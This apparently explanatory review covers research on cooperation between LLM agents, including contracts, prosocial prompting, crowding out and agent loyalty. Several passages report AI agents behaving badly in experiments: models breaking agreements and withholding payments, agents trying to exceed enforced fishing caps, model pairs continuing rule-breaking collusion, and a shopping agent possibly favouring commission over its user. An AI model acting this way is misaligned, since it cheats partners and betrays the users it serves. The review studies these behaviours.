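Huang and colleagues use "mechanism" for any rule a designer can add to a game, including fines, transfers, restrictions and recommendations. For each possible state of the world, let W* be the highest total payoff that any combination of actions could bring. Let W(M) be the total in the best Nash equilibrium available to selfish agents under mechanism M. The *cooperation gap* is the average difference between them:

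Δ(M) = average over all states of [W* − W(M)].

In the example, W* is 6 and a contract on delivery alone gives a W(M) of 4, so the gap is 2.

The theorem's key assumption is that, under every available mechanism, there is some chance of a state in which no outcome with the highest total is a Nash equilibrium. In those states, the agents' best equilibrium must fall short of W*. In all other states, it cannot exceed W*. The average difference, Δ(M), is therefore greater than zero for every available mechanism.

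The theorem assumes that no available contract can make the best outcome stable, which is almost the same as its conclusion that every contract loses something. It also doesn't show that the loss is large. The lower bound is the smallest loss from any outcome short of the best, multiplied by the probability of the least likely state. With 100 equally likely states and a smallest loss of 0.1, the guaranteed loss is only 0.001.

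Huang and colleagues prove that two conditions are enough, in a strict social dilemma, to make the assumption true. One is that some defection leaves exactly the same evidence as the best outcome, as happens with effort in the example. A contract must then pay the same in both cases, so the temptation to defect remains. The other is that payments are limited, and an agent gains more by defecting than the contract can take away. In that case, even perfect evidence doesn't help.

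The gap Δ(M) can be zero even when the best action varies between circumstances that a contract cannot distinguish. If the customer may need speed or reliability, the firms can leave the choice open until they know which, and then face a Hi-Lo game. Both choosing what the customer needs is an equilibrium, so the gap is zero. Selfish agents might still settle on the wrong option, but Δ(M) excludes that loss because it is based only on the best equilibrium.

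Huang and colleagues also prove that the best outcome becomes an equilibrium when λ is large enough, provided the agents can tell which outcome is best. Part of the agents' advantage over a contract may therefore come from what they know. If neither agent knew what the customer needed, they would not learn it by caring about others.

### When a contract can still buy effort

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the key assumption fails if transfers are unlimited and can depend on the right outcome. Such transfers can work even when they are based on weak evidence of effort. For example, if tests flag 30% of careless work and 20% of careful work, a payment above 5 from a flagged firm to an unflagged one makes high effort dominant, provided the firms can pay that much.

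If the firms can measure what each gains from the other's work, they could also agree to share those gains instead of contracting on effort. High effort lowers the provider's own payoff by 0.5 and raises the other firm's by 1.5, so a contract that returns more than a third of that gain to the provider makes high effort worthwhile.

*Contracting for LLM Delegation* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026) analyses a similar arrangement. The client cannot see which language model an agent runs or how much computation it uses, but can see the quality of the output and pay the agent a share of the output's value. In tests calibrated on mathematics and general-knowledge benchmarks, learning algorithms for both sides settled close to the theoretical equilibrium. However, the value of well-written shared code is much harder to measure than performance on benchmark questions, which have known answers.

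Yao, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Renegotiable Option Protect Investment Between LLM Agents?*, studied a seller that can spend $8,000 to adapt a product for its only possible buyer. Adapting the product raises its value to the buyer from $10,000 to $22,000. The buyer can see whether the seller adapted it, but no court can verify this. An option contract lets the buyer purchase at $15,000 or walk away. The buyer will purchase only an adapted product, so the seller earns $7,000 by adapting. The enforcer needs to know only whether the buyer used the option.

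When Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol played this game, the seller adapted in all 288 games with the option. It never adapted in the 864 games that had no contract, a non-binding reference price, or an option that the buyer could decline before making its own offer. In this last case, the buyer would offer almost nothing for the finished product and the seller would accept. Removing the instruction to maximise profit did not change how often sellers adapted. In the laboratory experiment on which Yao and colleagues based their game, 67.2% of human pairs achieved the investment with the renegotiable option, compared with 41.5% with no contract.

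The two software firms could use an option if each could judge the other's work before paying for it. If careless work shows up only months later, nobody has the information needed to use an option, and the theorem's assumption is much more plausible.

Later work has sometimes dropped the assumption. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) write that under incomplete contracts "no mechanism" can eliminate the gap. Huang and colleagues write "no realistic mechanism" in their paper and "no common mechanism" in the conference abstract. Ng and Shen's experiment shows how much selfish agents can achieve when a program can see and carry out every trade. In the experiment, 18 such agents bartered goods with the help of a neutral mediator. The most effective attack by hostile agents reduced the honest agents' payoffs by 13.3%, but the market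 did not collapse.

### Three kinds of agent, three kinds of agreement

Huang and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemma 4 31B. They told selfish agents to maximise their own payoff and prosocial agents to maximise the group's total. Unprompted agents received neither instruction.

Each game described a business decision, such as whether two rival companies should enforce or relax safeguards against fraud, and listed the payoffs. In the hidden-effort Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent chose both an action and a level of effort. There were three contract conditions:

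- With no contract, the agents chose without communicating.
- With unenforced text, they could negotiate an agreement in ordinary language, knowing that nobody would enforce it.
- With enforced code, they negotiated in the same way, and another model turned the agreement into a program that could fine them, transfer payoffs or override their actions.

The program could detect the action but not the effort, and the experimenters reminded the agents that an agreement could not refer to effort. The table shows the percentage of games in which both agents cooperated with high effort, averaged over the five models.

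| Agents | No contract | Unenforced text | Enforced code |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Selfish** | 0 | 10.4 | 38.9 |
| **Unprompted** | 9.2 | 88.7 | 87.3 |
| **Prosocial** | 99.5 | 100 | 99.9 |

Enforced contracts helped selfish agents but left them 61 percentage points behind prosocial ones. In a version without hidden effort, the gap was 16 points and not statistically significant. This supports the idea that contracts fall short mainly when effort is hidden.

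The scores exaggerate what the selfish agents lost, however, because they count only games that reached the exact optimum. In the firms' Prisoner's Dilemma, Huang and colleagues' payoff formula gives the following results once a contract has secured cooperation:

| | High effort | Low effort |
|---|---|---|
| **High effort** | 1.83, 1.83 | 1.58, 2 |
| **Low effort** | 2, 1.58 | 1.5, 1.5 |

Unlike in the example with 2 and 1.5, an agent whose partner slacks does better by working hard. In the best equilibrium, one agent works hard and the other slacks. Their total is 3.58, about 2% below the maximum of 3.67, but this is scored as a complete failure. Even if both slack, the total is only 18% below the maximum.

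The selfish agents' actual payoffs under enforced code were 63% of what prosocial agents earned without a contract. Hidden effort probably explains only part of this shortfall, since the contracts secured cooperation in just 82% of games. The 63% figure is also hard to interpret because some payoffs were negative and the ratio depends on each game's zero point.

### Why unenforced text did as well as code

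For unprompted agents, an agreement raised the score by almost 80 points, and enforcing it added nothing on average. The agents may simply have kept the agreement because they were told to. A sample prompt from the experiment follows the agreement with "Honor your commitment and follow the agreed terms." The text condition therefore combined an agreement with an instruction to keep it.

That instruction does not fully explain the result, because the agreements could not mention effort. An agent could have complied with "both players enforce safeguards" while making little effort. In most games, both agents chose high effort anyway. They may have followed the spirit of the agreement, or come to see the decision as a shared one. The wording of the options may also have influenced them, since "High Effort" sounds more honourable than "Low Effort". CoopEval avoided this problem by giving its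 actions neutral labels.

Unenforced text contracts did little for agents instructed to be selfish. GPT-5.4 mini reached the best outcome in 52% of games, and the other four models never did.

The models also differed in ways the averages don't show. Enforced code raised Grok's score from 59.3% to 80%, while the other four models scored between 4 and 11 points lower with code than with text. In another experiment, Huang and colleagues gave Grok identical agreements and changed only what they told it about enforcement. Grok broke 4% of the agreements when told they would be enforced and 27.3% otherwise.

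In the Stag Hunt version of the hidden-effort game, unprompted agents scored 94.4% with text and 82.4% with code. Crowding out, in which an outside incentive weakens an agent's own motive to cooperate, could explain this drop, but so could badly written contracts.

Newer models do not reliably keep unenforced agreements when they have their own goal to pursue. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* tested Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol on 11-week supply contracts, with instructions to maximise their own utility. When their partners kept to the contract, the agents broke it first in 16% to 90% of games, depending on the model and its role. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate as a customer, typically because it withheld the final payment after receiving all the goods. Making the contracts easier to fulfil did not help.

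Prompts that forbade this or mentioned future dealings cut the rate to between 2.8% and 13.1%. So an instruction to honour an agreement can produce much of the cooperation that readers of Huang and colleagues' table might attribute to the agreement itself. Two firms cannot rely on an unenforced written agreement if either has told its agent to maximise profit.

### Whether a model has a stable λ

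Huang and colleagues also estimated each model's λ from its unprompted choices in games with no contract and no hidden effort. The estimate was at least 4.1 for GPT-4o and between 0 and 0.11 for the other four models. The researchers conclude that most current models won't close the cooperation gap without explicit prosocial instructions.

Their own results with unenforced text count against this conclusion. A few lines of agreement that nobody enforced raised the four models' average score in the hidden-effort game from under 1% to about 88%, which should not have happened if λ were a fixed trait close to zero. The estimates describe how the models behaved in one setting.

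Research on newer models also suggests that their concern for others depends on the setting. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026) gave agents a choice between a reward for themselves and a costly check that could protect another agent from a hidden danger. In one version, a successful check was worth 1 to the team, and the agent received a share α of that value but bore the full cost of 0.35 + k. The check therefore benefited the team whenever its cost was below 1, but benefited the agent only if α was above 0.35 + k. Effort in the firms' example has the same structure. It costs 2, which is two thirds of the total benefit of 3, but the firm that makes the effort receives only half the benefit.

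GPT-5.6 Sol followed its private incentive almost exactly. Claude Opus 4.8 made the check in 46.3% of cases where checking lowered its own payoff, and Claude Fable 5 did so in 97.9%, although both Claude models answered questions about the payoffs correctly.

These partners followed a script that guaranteed a check would succeed. When every agent made its own decisions, Fable 5 checked 55.6% of the time when checking had no direct cost and 5.6% of the time when it cost 0.15. The team never fully succeeded at any cost level. A developer who had seen only the scripted version would have greatly overestimated Fable 5's willingness to help.

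Models may not cooperate even when explicitly told to. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), some models ignored the group's results despite such instructions, even though helping had no downside for them. Tiny incentives were enough to make them help. For such models, a small contractual payment could work better than an appeal to the common good.

### Fishing from a shared lake

The other main experiment was a simulation in which five agents fish from the same lake. The lake holds up to 100 tons of fish, and after each month's catch, the remaining stock doubles, up to that limit. If the lake starts full, each agent can therefore take 10 tons a month and the lake will refill every time, for a combined catch of 600 tons over the maximum of 12 months. If the stock falls below 5 tons, fishing ends for good.

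Groups contained zero to five prosocial agents. The agents could talk in every condition, and in the contract conditions they could also adopt rules by majority vote. Replacing five selfish agents with five prosocial ones raised the total catch by about 120 tons on average and made the fish stock last about four months longer. Unenforced text contracts raised the catch by about 30 tons. Contracts enforced as code lowered it by 28 tons when the fish stock grew at a steady rate and made little difference when growth was random.

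The enforced contracts failed largely because their caps were far below what the lake could sustain. A cap of 3 tons each, which Huang and colleagues imposed in a side experiment, allows a catch of only 180 tons in 12 months. With a steady growth rate, contracts helped selfish groups keep fishing for 8.3 months instead of 6.2, but the groups caught only 65% of what the lake could have sustained, instead of 84%. Agents also renegotiated in only 12.2% of the rounds in which the current contract was clearly inefficient.

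The theorem doesn't describe this kind of failure, because these groups could have written a much better contract. They knew the growth rate, the program could monitor every catch, and a cap of 10 tons each would have kept a full lake productive. Random growth makes a good contract harder to write, but everyone can still see how many fish there are, so the contract can set the cap as a share of the stock.

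Prosocial agents also sometimes drafted bad contracts. In one set of five runs with random growth and enforced code, all-prosocial groups of GPT-4o agents always avoided a collapse, but in three of the runs each agent caught only about a ton a month.

Selfish agents also tried to exceed the cap in 28.2% of rounds under enforced contracts, and the program cut their catches back to the limit. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that the agents were still inclined to defect. The evidence is weaker if a contract only trims the excess, because an agent risks nothing by trying to take more. In either case, those agents would probably have overfished without enforcement.

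### Substitutes or complements

Huang and colleagues conclude that contracts and prosocial agents are substitutes when a contract can cover everything that matters, and complements when it cannot. In economics, two things are complements if each adds more when the other is present, and substitutes if each adds less. By that definition, contracts and prosocial agents were substitutes in the hidden-effort results. The prosocial instruction added 99.5 points without a contract and 61 points with enforced code. Enforced code added 38.9 points for selfish agents and 0.4 for prosocial ones. Contracts could not have added much more for prosocial agents, who were already close to 100% without them.

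Contracts and group-mindedness can still be complements when agents care about others only moderately. In the firms' full problem, an agent first decides whether to deliver at all. Careful delivery lowers its own firm's net payoff by 1.5 and raises the total by 2, so without a contract the agent needs a λ above 0.75 to deliver carefully. If a contract secures delivery, the agent only needs a λ above 0.5 to work hard. The table shows the firms' total payoff for two selfish agents and for two agents with a λ of 0.6.

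| | No contract | Contract on delivery |
|---|---|---|
| **λ = 0** | 2 | 4 |
| **λ = 0.6** | 2 | 6 |

In this example, moderate concern for others adds nothing alone, a contract alone adds 2, and the two together add 4. Huang and colleagues could not have found this pattern in their experiments, because their prosocial instruction removed the agent's own payoff from its goal entirely. A test with intermediate values of λ might find it.

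In a workshop presentation, several of the same researchers, including Guzman Piedrahita and Jin, argue that "aligned individuals are not enough" and that agents need group-level institutions. This is compatible with their other position, since contracts and good motives may each be insufficient alone.

### A group goal is not team reasoning

The near-perfect prosocial scores do not support "we"-framing, because the prosocial prompt in the fishing simulation changed each agent's goal but left it to decide as an individual, like Bacharach's benefactors. The prompt told each agent to maximise the group's catch and explained that the whole catch counted as that agent's own reward.

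The matrix games could not distinguish between the two kinds of reasoning. Huang and colleagues define a social dilemma so that switching from defection to cooperation always raises the total, whatever the others do. In their hidden-effort games, a cooperating agent also always raises the total by choosing high effort over low. An agent that wants the highest total therefore has a dominant action, even in their Stag Hunts, and doesn't need to consider what "we" should do. Hi-Lo falls outside the definition because an agent that switches to Hi while the other plays Lo lowers the total from 2 to 0. The experiments therefore left out the games in which prosocial agents can get stuck and team reasoners should do better.

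The definition also excludes the variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which the row firm gets 5 for defecting alone. Maximising the total there would sacrifice the column firm. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they chose settings in which the highest total is also fair to everyone.

The unprompted agents that negotiated an agreement provide something closer to a test of "we"-framing, because nobody had changed their goal. To isolate the effect of the framing, an experimenter could remove the instruction to honour the agreement, give the levels of effort neutral names, and tell some agents "you have each agreed to cooperate" and others "the two of you are working on this together". If the second wording produced more hidden effort even without an agreement, the agents could not merely be keeping their word, although they might still be inferring that they were expected to cooperate.

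Prosocial agents also remain open to exploitation. If one firm's agent works hard under the delivery contract and the other's is selfish, the first firm gets 1.5 and the second gets 3.5. Working hard gives the first firm more on average than it would get if both slacked only if the other agent has a more than one in three chance of working hard. A team reasoner of Sugden's kind would want assurance before taking that risk, but an agent that maximises the total payoff works hard regardless.

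The lake is even more fragile, because if four agents take 10 tons each from a full lake, the fifth can take the remaining 60 and end the fishing for everyone. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a single selfish agent can cause a collapse, and suggest that agents could inspect one another's code for prosocial instructions before working together.

An ordinary contract can limit what a firm loses when its prosocial agent deals with a selfish one. Without a contract, a fully prosocial agent would deliver careful work and its selfish partner would deliver nothing, leaving the first firm with −0.5 and the other with 4.5. A contract that enforces delivery raises the first firm's payoff to 1.5, above the 1 it would get if both agents defected. A firm could then reasonably send a prosocial agent even if it expected the other side to do only what the contract required.

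## Whether contracts weaken the motive to cooperate

That advice assumes that an agent cares as much about the other firm under a contract as it did without one, but people often care less. The economist Thomas Schelling worked at the White House in the early 1950s, when Friday meetings regularly carried over into Saturday morning and nobody objected. After the President ordered overtime pay for Saturday work, Schelling recalled, the Saturday meetings virtually disappeared, though the cost of the overtime may have been part of the reason. *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences* (Bowles and Polanía-Reyes, 2012) begins with this story and reviews fifty experiments on how incentives affect people's other reasons for doing the right thing.

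### Direct and indirect effects

An incentive affects behaviour directly by changing the payoff from each action. It may also affect behaviour indirectly, by changing how much people care about anything besides that payoff. Economists usually assume that the indirect effect is zero. *Crowding out* means that the incentive weakens a person's other motives, and *crowding in* means that it strengthens them.

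The model that Bowles and Polanía-Reyes use can be adapted to the two firms' Prisoner's Dilemma. Take an agent with weight λ on total welfare, under a contract that makes a lone defector pay t to the other firm. Whatever the other agent does, cooperating instead of defecting changes its own firm's payoff by t − 1 and raises the total by 1. Its net reason to cooperate is therefore t − 1 + λ. Now suppose that the contract also changes λ to λ(1 + c + mt). Here c is the effect of having any contract at all, and m is the effect of each unit of payment. Compared with no contract, the agent's reason to cooperate changes by

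t + λ(c + mt).

The first term is the direct effect and the second is the indirect one. If c or m is negative enough, the sum is negative and the contract backfires.

For example, an agent with λ = 1.2 cooperates without a contract, since 1.2 − 1 = 0.2. Suppose any contract halves its concern for the total, so c = −0.5 and m = 0. With a payment of 0.3, its reason to cooperate becomes 0.3 − 1 + 0.6 = −0.1, and it defects. A payment above 0.4 makes it cooperate again, and one above 1 would do so even if λ fell to zero.

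Crowding out therefore matters most when the payment is small or the contract leaves out part of the work. In the firms' full problem, careful work requires a λ above 0.75 without a contract and above 0.5 with a contract on delivery. Two agents with λ = 0.8 produce a total of 6 without a contract. If a contract on delivery cuts their λ to 0.4, they still deliver but stop being careful. The total then drops to 4, a loss that someone checking only deliveries would miss.

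An incentive can succeed while crowding out most of the original motive. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes describe an experiment in which 192 German students contributed to a common project, and some groups offered a bonus to the highest contributor.

| | No bonus | Low bonus | High bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Best contribution for a selfish player** | 25 | 30 | 50 |
| **Average contribution** | 37 | 38 | 53 |
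| **Difference** | 12 | 8 | 3 |

The high bonus raised contributions by 16 units, but the students now gave barely more than selfish players would have.

### Fines, minimums and courts

The best-known evidence comes from day-care centres in Haifa, where parents often came late to collect their children. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) followed ten centres for twenty weeks. After four weeks, six randomly chosen centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels (under $3) for each child whose parents were more than ten minutes late. These centres dropped the fine at the start of week 17. The table gives the average number of late arrivals per centre each week.

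| | Before the fine | With the fine | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Six centres with a fine** | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| **Four centres without** | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

In the popular reading, the fine turned lateness into a service that parents could buy without guilt. Gneezy and Rustichini offer another explanation. The parents' contract gave the closing time but no penalty for missing it, so parents may have feared that a centre would eventually do something drastic, such as expelling the child. They could infer from the fine that nothing worse than paying 10 shekels would happen. Lateness rose gradually over three or four weeks, as it would if parents were testing this, and removing the fine gave them no reason to start worrying again. If this is right, the parents' motives need not have changed. An agent could likewise infer from a small penalty clause between the two firms that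 breaking the agreement has no other consequences.

*Is a Fine Still a Price?* (Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues, 2020) did not reproduce the result in an online survey that described the day-care situation and asked people how they would behave. Fines reduced respondents' expected lateness, which returned to its earlier level when the fines were removed. There was very little crowding out of social motives. But people may be poor judges of how they would act on a real working day, so the survey casts doubt on the explanation more than on the Haifa figures.

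In Falk and Kosfeld's *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), one player (the agent) started with 120 points and chose how many to pass to another (the principal), who received double that number. Before the agent chose, the principal could require a minimum. When the available minimum was 10 points, agents passed on an average of 23 if the principal left them free and 17.5 if the principal imposed it. Most of the agents who reacted badly saw the minimum as a sign of distrust and a limit on their freedom. Most principals seem to have expected this, because Falk and Kosfeld's working paper, *Distrust* (2004), reports that the majority imposed no minimum. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues later repeated the experiment four times and found that the negative reaction to control was usually too small to outweigh its benefits.

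In *More Order with Less Law*, Bohnet, Frey and Huck (2001) varied how likely a court was to enforce a contract. One player decided whether to enter the contract without knowing whether the other would perform it. The second player performed more often when enforcement was strong or weak than when it was in between.

A small example shows how this could happen. If A stays out, A and B get 1 each. If A enters and B performs, each gets 2. If A enters and B breaches, A gets 0 and B gets 3.5, but a court may then make B pay A 2.

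| Chance of enforcement | A expects from a breach | B expects from a breach | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 0.2 | 3.3 | A deals only with partners it trusts |
| **60%** | 1.2 | 2.3 | A deals with anyone, and breaching pays |
| **90%** | 1.8 | 1.7 | Even a selfish B performs |

Medium enforcement of contracts could be worse than weak enforcement. With weak enforcement, a reputation for honesty earns B a contract it would not otherwise get, provided A can tell who is honest. With medium enforcement, A no longer needs to be careful, so honest partners earn less than dishonest ones and honesty gradually becomes rarer.

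Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Doing Away with Lawyers* describes a 2002 study by Deepak Malhotra and Keith Murnighan in which people who cooperated under binding contracts did not take each other's cooperation as evidence of trustworthiness. Non-binding contracts interfered less with this inference, because people could still credit their partner for keeping to the terms.

It is sensible to infer less about a partner's trustworthiness from cooperation when a contract is binding. Suppose that half of all partners are trustworthy and half are selfish. If a binding contract makes everyone cooperate, seeing a partner cooperate leaves the chance that it is trustworthy at 1/2. If the agreement is not binding, and trustworthy partners always keep it while selfish ones keep it one time in five, the chance rises to 5/6. The abstract of *Are non-binding contracts really not worth the paper?*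 (2006) reports more trade under non-binding contracts than under contracts that bound some of the players, although standard theory predicts the reverse.

### Three explanations and what they mean for "we"

The first explanation is that a contract signals distrust. If the other firm's agent insists on penalties, it evidently expects defection, which makes it harder to see the two as a team. The effect should depend on who asked for the contract. *Trust and the Law* (2022), a review, finds that rules imposed from outside or by one party tend to replace trust, while rules that people adopt by vote tend to strengthen cooperation. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes also describe a game in which investors could threaten to fine partners who returned too little money. One third of the investors gave up this option, and they earned 50% more than those who used it. Some of that difference may be due to other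 differences between investors who give up a threat and those who use it.

A second possibility is that payments make people see the relationship as a market. In Bacharach's terms, a contract leads them to ask "what should I do?" instead of "what should we do?" This should happen no matter who introduced the payment, and even when the payment is tiny. This explanation also suggests that the contract's wording matters, since "our shared commitment" may preserve the "we" frame better than "penalty schedule". About half of the fifty experiments fit this explanation and 29% fit the distrust explanation, and some fit both.

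However, a fine can also draw attention to the group. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes report an experiment with Colombian villagers who shared a simulated natural resource. Without a fine, the villagers took 44% less than the amount that would have been best for each individually. With a small fine, they took 55% less than that amount, adjusted for the fine, and a larger fine had almost no further effect. If the fine reminded the villagers that they faced a common problem, as the researcher who ran the experiment thought, it worked as "we"-framing.

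The last explanation is that a contract makes good conduct uninformative, as in Malhotra and Murnighan's study. The agent is still willing to act for the group, but it has less evidence that the other agent is too. This would affect Sugden's team reasoners, who need assurance about each other, but not an agent that always maximises the total. The damage would appear when the contract ended or where it left the agents to rely on trust.

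### When enforcement supplies assurance

A contract can also give such agents the assurance they lack. A *conditional cooperator* wants to cooperate with those who cooperate and to avoid being exploited by those who don't. Suppose that an agent dislikes defecting against a cooperator as much as losing k units, and believes that the other will cooperate with probability p. In the firms' Prisoner's Dilemma, with a payment of t from a lone defector to its victim, the agent should cooperate if

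p > (1 − t)/k.

Without a contract, an agent with k = 2 needs to think the other agent is more likely than not to cooperate. A payment of 0.5 lowers that threshold to one quarter, even though it is too small to stop a selfish agent from defecting. This weak contract works by reducing what an agent loses when it trusts one that defects. But if the contract also halved k, the threshold would go back to one half.

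This can make trust more valuable under strong enforcement than under weak enforcement. Bartling, Fehr and colleagues (2025), in *The Complementarity between Trust and Contract Enforcement*, varied trust and enforcement separately in an experiment with principals and agents. More trust did little for the gains from trade when enforcement was weak but raised them considerably when it was strong. They explain this by equilibrium selection. When nothing can deter defection, optimistic beliefs about a selfish partner don't help. With better enforcement, both a good and a bad equilibrium may be possible, and trust helps people reach the good one. The firms face the same situation when a contract takes effect only if both sign it.

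### Whether language models respond in the same way

None of this shows that language models react to contracts as people do. They may have learned the pattern from human writing, or training may have made them respond quite differently. Existing studies cover parts of the question, but no published experiment appears to have removed a contract from models that had been cooperating under it and compared them with models that never had one.

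Offering a model money may have little effect on its performance, although the two results below don't concern cooperation. *Artificial Effort* (2026) promised 23 models fifty cents for each correct answer, and their average accuracy was 68.6% with the offer and 68.1% without it. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports something closer to crowding out in Mistral 7B, a small model. A prompt about money slightly lowered its performance and the motivation it reported after the task. But prompts about competition and purpose also lowered performance, so money may not have been the cause.

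Payments helped when they rewarded cooperation. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, agents received $1,000, a tenth of the value of a task, for each truthful message they sent. OpenAI's o3 more than doubled its performance, and GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-R1 improved by 50% to 80%. These models had cooperated poorly before, so they had little motive to cooperate that the payment could displace. Crowding out should be easiest to find in models that already help without payment.

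The results on weak sanctions are mixed. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026), Qwen 2.5 models could pay to punish one another in a ten-round public goods game. This option raises people's final contributions by about 12 tokens out of 20, but it lowered the models' by 0.25 to 2.3 tokens. Calling the sanction a "fee" instead of a "punishment" made no consistent difference, which counts against the market explanation for these models. The decline may not reflect crowding out, because several of the models punished high contributors more than low ones, which gave agents a self-interested reason to contribute less.

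In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026), Grok 3 contributed something in 16% of its decisions without a manager, and in all of them when a manager could reward and punish. However, the groups with managers could also talk, and in a separate test talking alone raised Grok's rate of contributing from 4.5% to 95%. Most of the improvement may therefore have come from talking rather than enforcement.

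Sanctions may also leave a model's conduct unchanged. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) found in *Guardrails Between Agents* that in a simulated town of Grok agents, those sanctioned typically committed another crime within an hour of game time. Almost all the sanctions went to a single agent whose prompt had encouraged crime, so the result is weak evidence about agents that start out willing to cooperate.

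Experiments that tell models to be selfish can't show whether contracts weaken the motive to cooperate either, because the instruction removes that motive. This applies to CoopEval and to the selfish agents in Huang and colleagues' simulation that kept trying to exceed enforced fishing limits.

The closest test of what happens after removing a contract involves a reward for breaking a rule. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) found that pairs of models often kept breaking the rule together after the reward had stopped, but not after the experimenter had erased their memory. Cooperation under a contract might likewise continue after the contract ends, which is the opposite of what Malhotra and Murnighan's results suggest.

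If contracts weaken the motive to cooperate in models as they can in people, models may also be likely to choose such contracts. Malenfant cites a 2025 experiment by Kirshner and colleagues in which models acting as employers preferred enforceable incentive contracts to arrangements based on trust. By contrast, most of Falk and Kosfeld's human principals preferred to trust.

### A test that would settle it

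An experimenter could use the firms' full game, with its choices about delivery and effort. Some agents would play ten rounds without a contract. Others would have an enforced contract on delivery, a contract with a payment too small to deter a selfish agent, or an unenforced agreement. In half the contract groups the partner would demand the terms, and in the other half the platform would impose them. A scripted partner would deliver every time in every group, so all the agents would see the same conduct. The experimenter would then announce that any contract had ended and run ten more rounds, with either the same partner or a new one.

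The models would need neutral action labels and no instruction to maximise their own points. They would also have to cooperate some of the time at the start, because a contract cannot weaken a motive they don't have. The table shows how each explanation predicts the models would behave compared with agents that never had a contract.

| Explanation | Careful work in the first round of the contract | Cooperation afterwards, same partner | Cooperation afterwards, new partner |
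|---|---|---|---|
| **Distrust** | Lower if the partner demanded the contract | Lower if the partner demanded the contract | No change |
| **Market frame** | Lower whoever introduced it | Lower while the frame lasts | Lower while the frame lasts |
| **Uninformative conduct** | No change | Lower | No change |
| **Habit** | No change | Higher while the memory remains | Higher while the memory remains |

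Half of the agents in every group could also read that "the two of you are working on this together". If that sentence increased careful work without a contract but not with one, the contract would have cancelled the effect of the "we"-framing. If it increased careful work equally with and without a contract, the firms could use both remedies without either weakening the other.

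## Whom the agent serves and who is left outside the group

The sentence "the two of you are working on this together" refers to the two agents and leaves out the firms that sent them. A firm may be glad that its agent cooperates, but it bears the loss of whatever the agent gives away. Team reasoning and contracts both require a defined set of members, but neither theory determines who should be included. Agents may also group themselves arbitrarily, as when they formed factions around model names.

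### A buyer's agent and a seller's agent

Suppose a buyer's agent is negotiating for a used machine that is worth $100 to its user and $60 to the seller. Any price in between leaves the two users better off by $40 in total. Two agents that reason as a team and maximise the total should trade, but they have no reason to prefer one price to another, so the buyer's agent would not object to $99. It also has reason to reveal that its user would pay up to $100, because the pair needs to know whether a sale is worthwhile. A seller's agent that doesn't reason as a team can then ask for just under $100 and take nearly all of the gain for its own user.

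The team could aim for a fair division instead. If the baseline is no sale, Karpus and Radzvilas's measure gives a price of $80. But a tougher agent might have bought the machine for $70, and the user may not want to give up $10 for a stranger's benefit.

An agent that maximises the total can even make purchases that its user would refuse. Say the seller's agent offers a service plan for $30 that is worth $20 to the buyer and costs the seller $5 to provide. The plan raises the total by $15, so the buyer's agent accepts it and leaves the buyer $10 worse off. A team reasoner of Sugden's kind would decline, because the purchase doesn't benefit both sides.

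With a contract, each agent can stay loyal to its user and still cooperate. For example, an agent buying a machine can bargain over the price as hard as its user wants, then put the money in escrow so that the seller can safely ship the machine. But the contract doesn't make the price fair, and a weak negotiator will still pay too much.

An agent may have divided loyalties before it deals with any other party. *AI agents are starting to act for consumers*, a summary by the law firm Bristows of research from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), asks what happens if an agent puts commercial incentives above the consumer's interests. A shopping agent supplied by a marketplace that earns commission might do this even if it had no concern for the seller.

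### Why a selfish user might want a cooperative agent

A loyal agent need not be selfish. In this example, each firm chooses an agent to play the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the agents can recognise each other's type. A conditional agent cooperates unless it expects the other to defect. The table shows what a firm earns with each type of agent.

| The firm's agent | Other agent is selfish | Other always cooperates | Other is conditional |
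|---|---|---|---|
| **Selfish** | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| **Always cooperates** | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| **Conditional** | 1 | 2 | 2 |

A conditional agent earns as much as a selfish one against a selfish partner, and 2 instead of 1 against another conditional agent. The selfish agent does better only against agents that always cooperate, and firms have little reason to send those, since a conditional agent never earns less than they do. A firm that cares only about its own profit may therefore want an agent that passes up a chance to exploit its partner. CoopEval's mediators use the same idea.

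The argument depends on how well the agents recognise each other. Let r be the probability that a conditional agent identifies the other's type correctly, and let x be the share of other firms that send conditional agents, while the rest send selfish ones. If conditional agents cooperate only with those they judge to be conditional, a conditional agent earns r + x on average and a selfish one earns 1 + 2x(1 − r). For r above one half, the conditional agent is the better choice if

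x > (1 − r)/(2r − 1).

At 90% accuracy, more than one in eight of the other firms must send conditional agents. At 80%, more than one in three must. If accuracy is two thirds or lower, a selfish agent always does at least as well as a conditional one.

The firm may also change its mind. Once the other agent has decided to cooperate, a secret order to defect would earn the firm 3 instead of 2, so the other side needs assurance that the firm can't give such an order. A contract with a transfer above 1 removes the temptation, so the agent can serve the firm by cooperating.

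### One agent for each user or one for everybody

Users could avoid these problems by sharing an agent. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared shared agents with separate ones in 77 scenarios. In one environment, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. The table shows how much of the best possible value each arrangement achieved.

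| Arrangement | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| **One agent for everybody** | 64% | 32% |
| **One agent each, with messages** | 30% | 12% |
| **One agent each, without messages** | 7% | 2% |

Separate agents also produced worse group results in the other three environments, where they merged code before a deadline, booked urgent patients at a clinic, or arranged group orders and trips.

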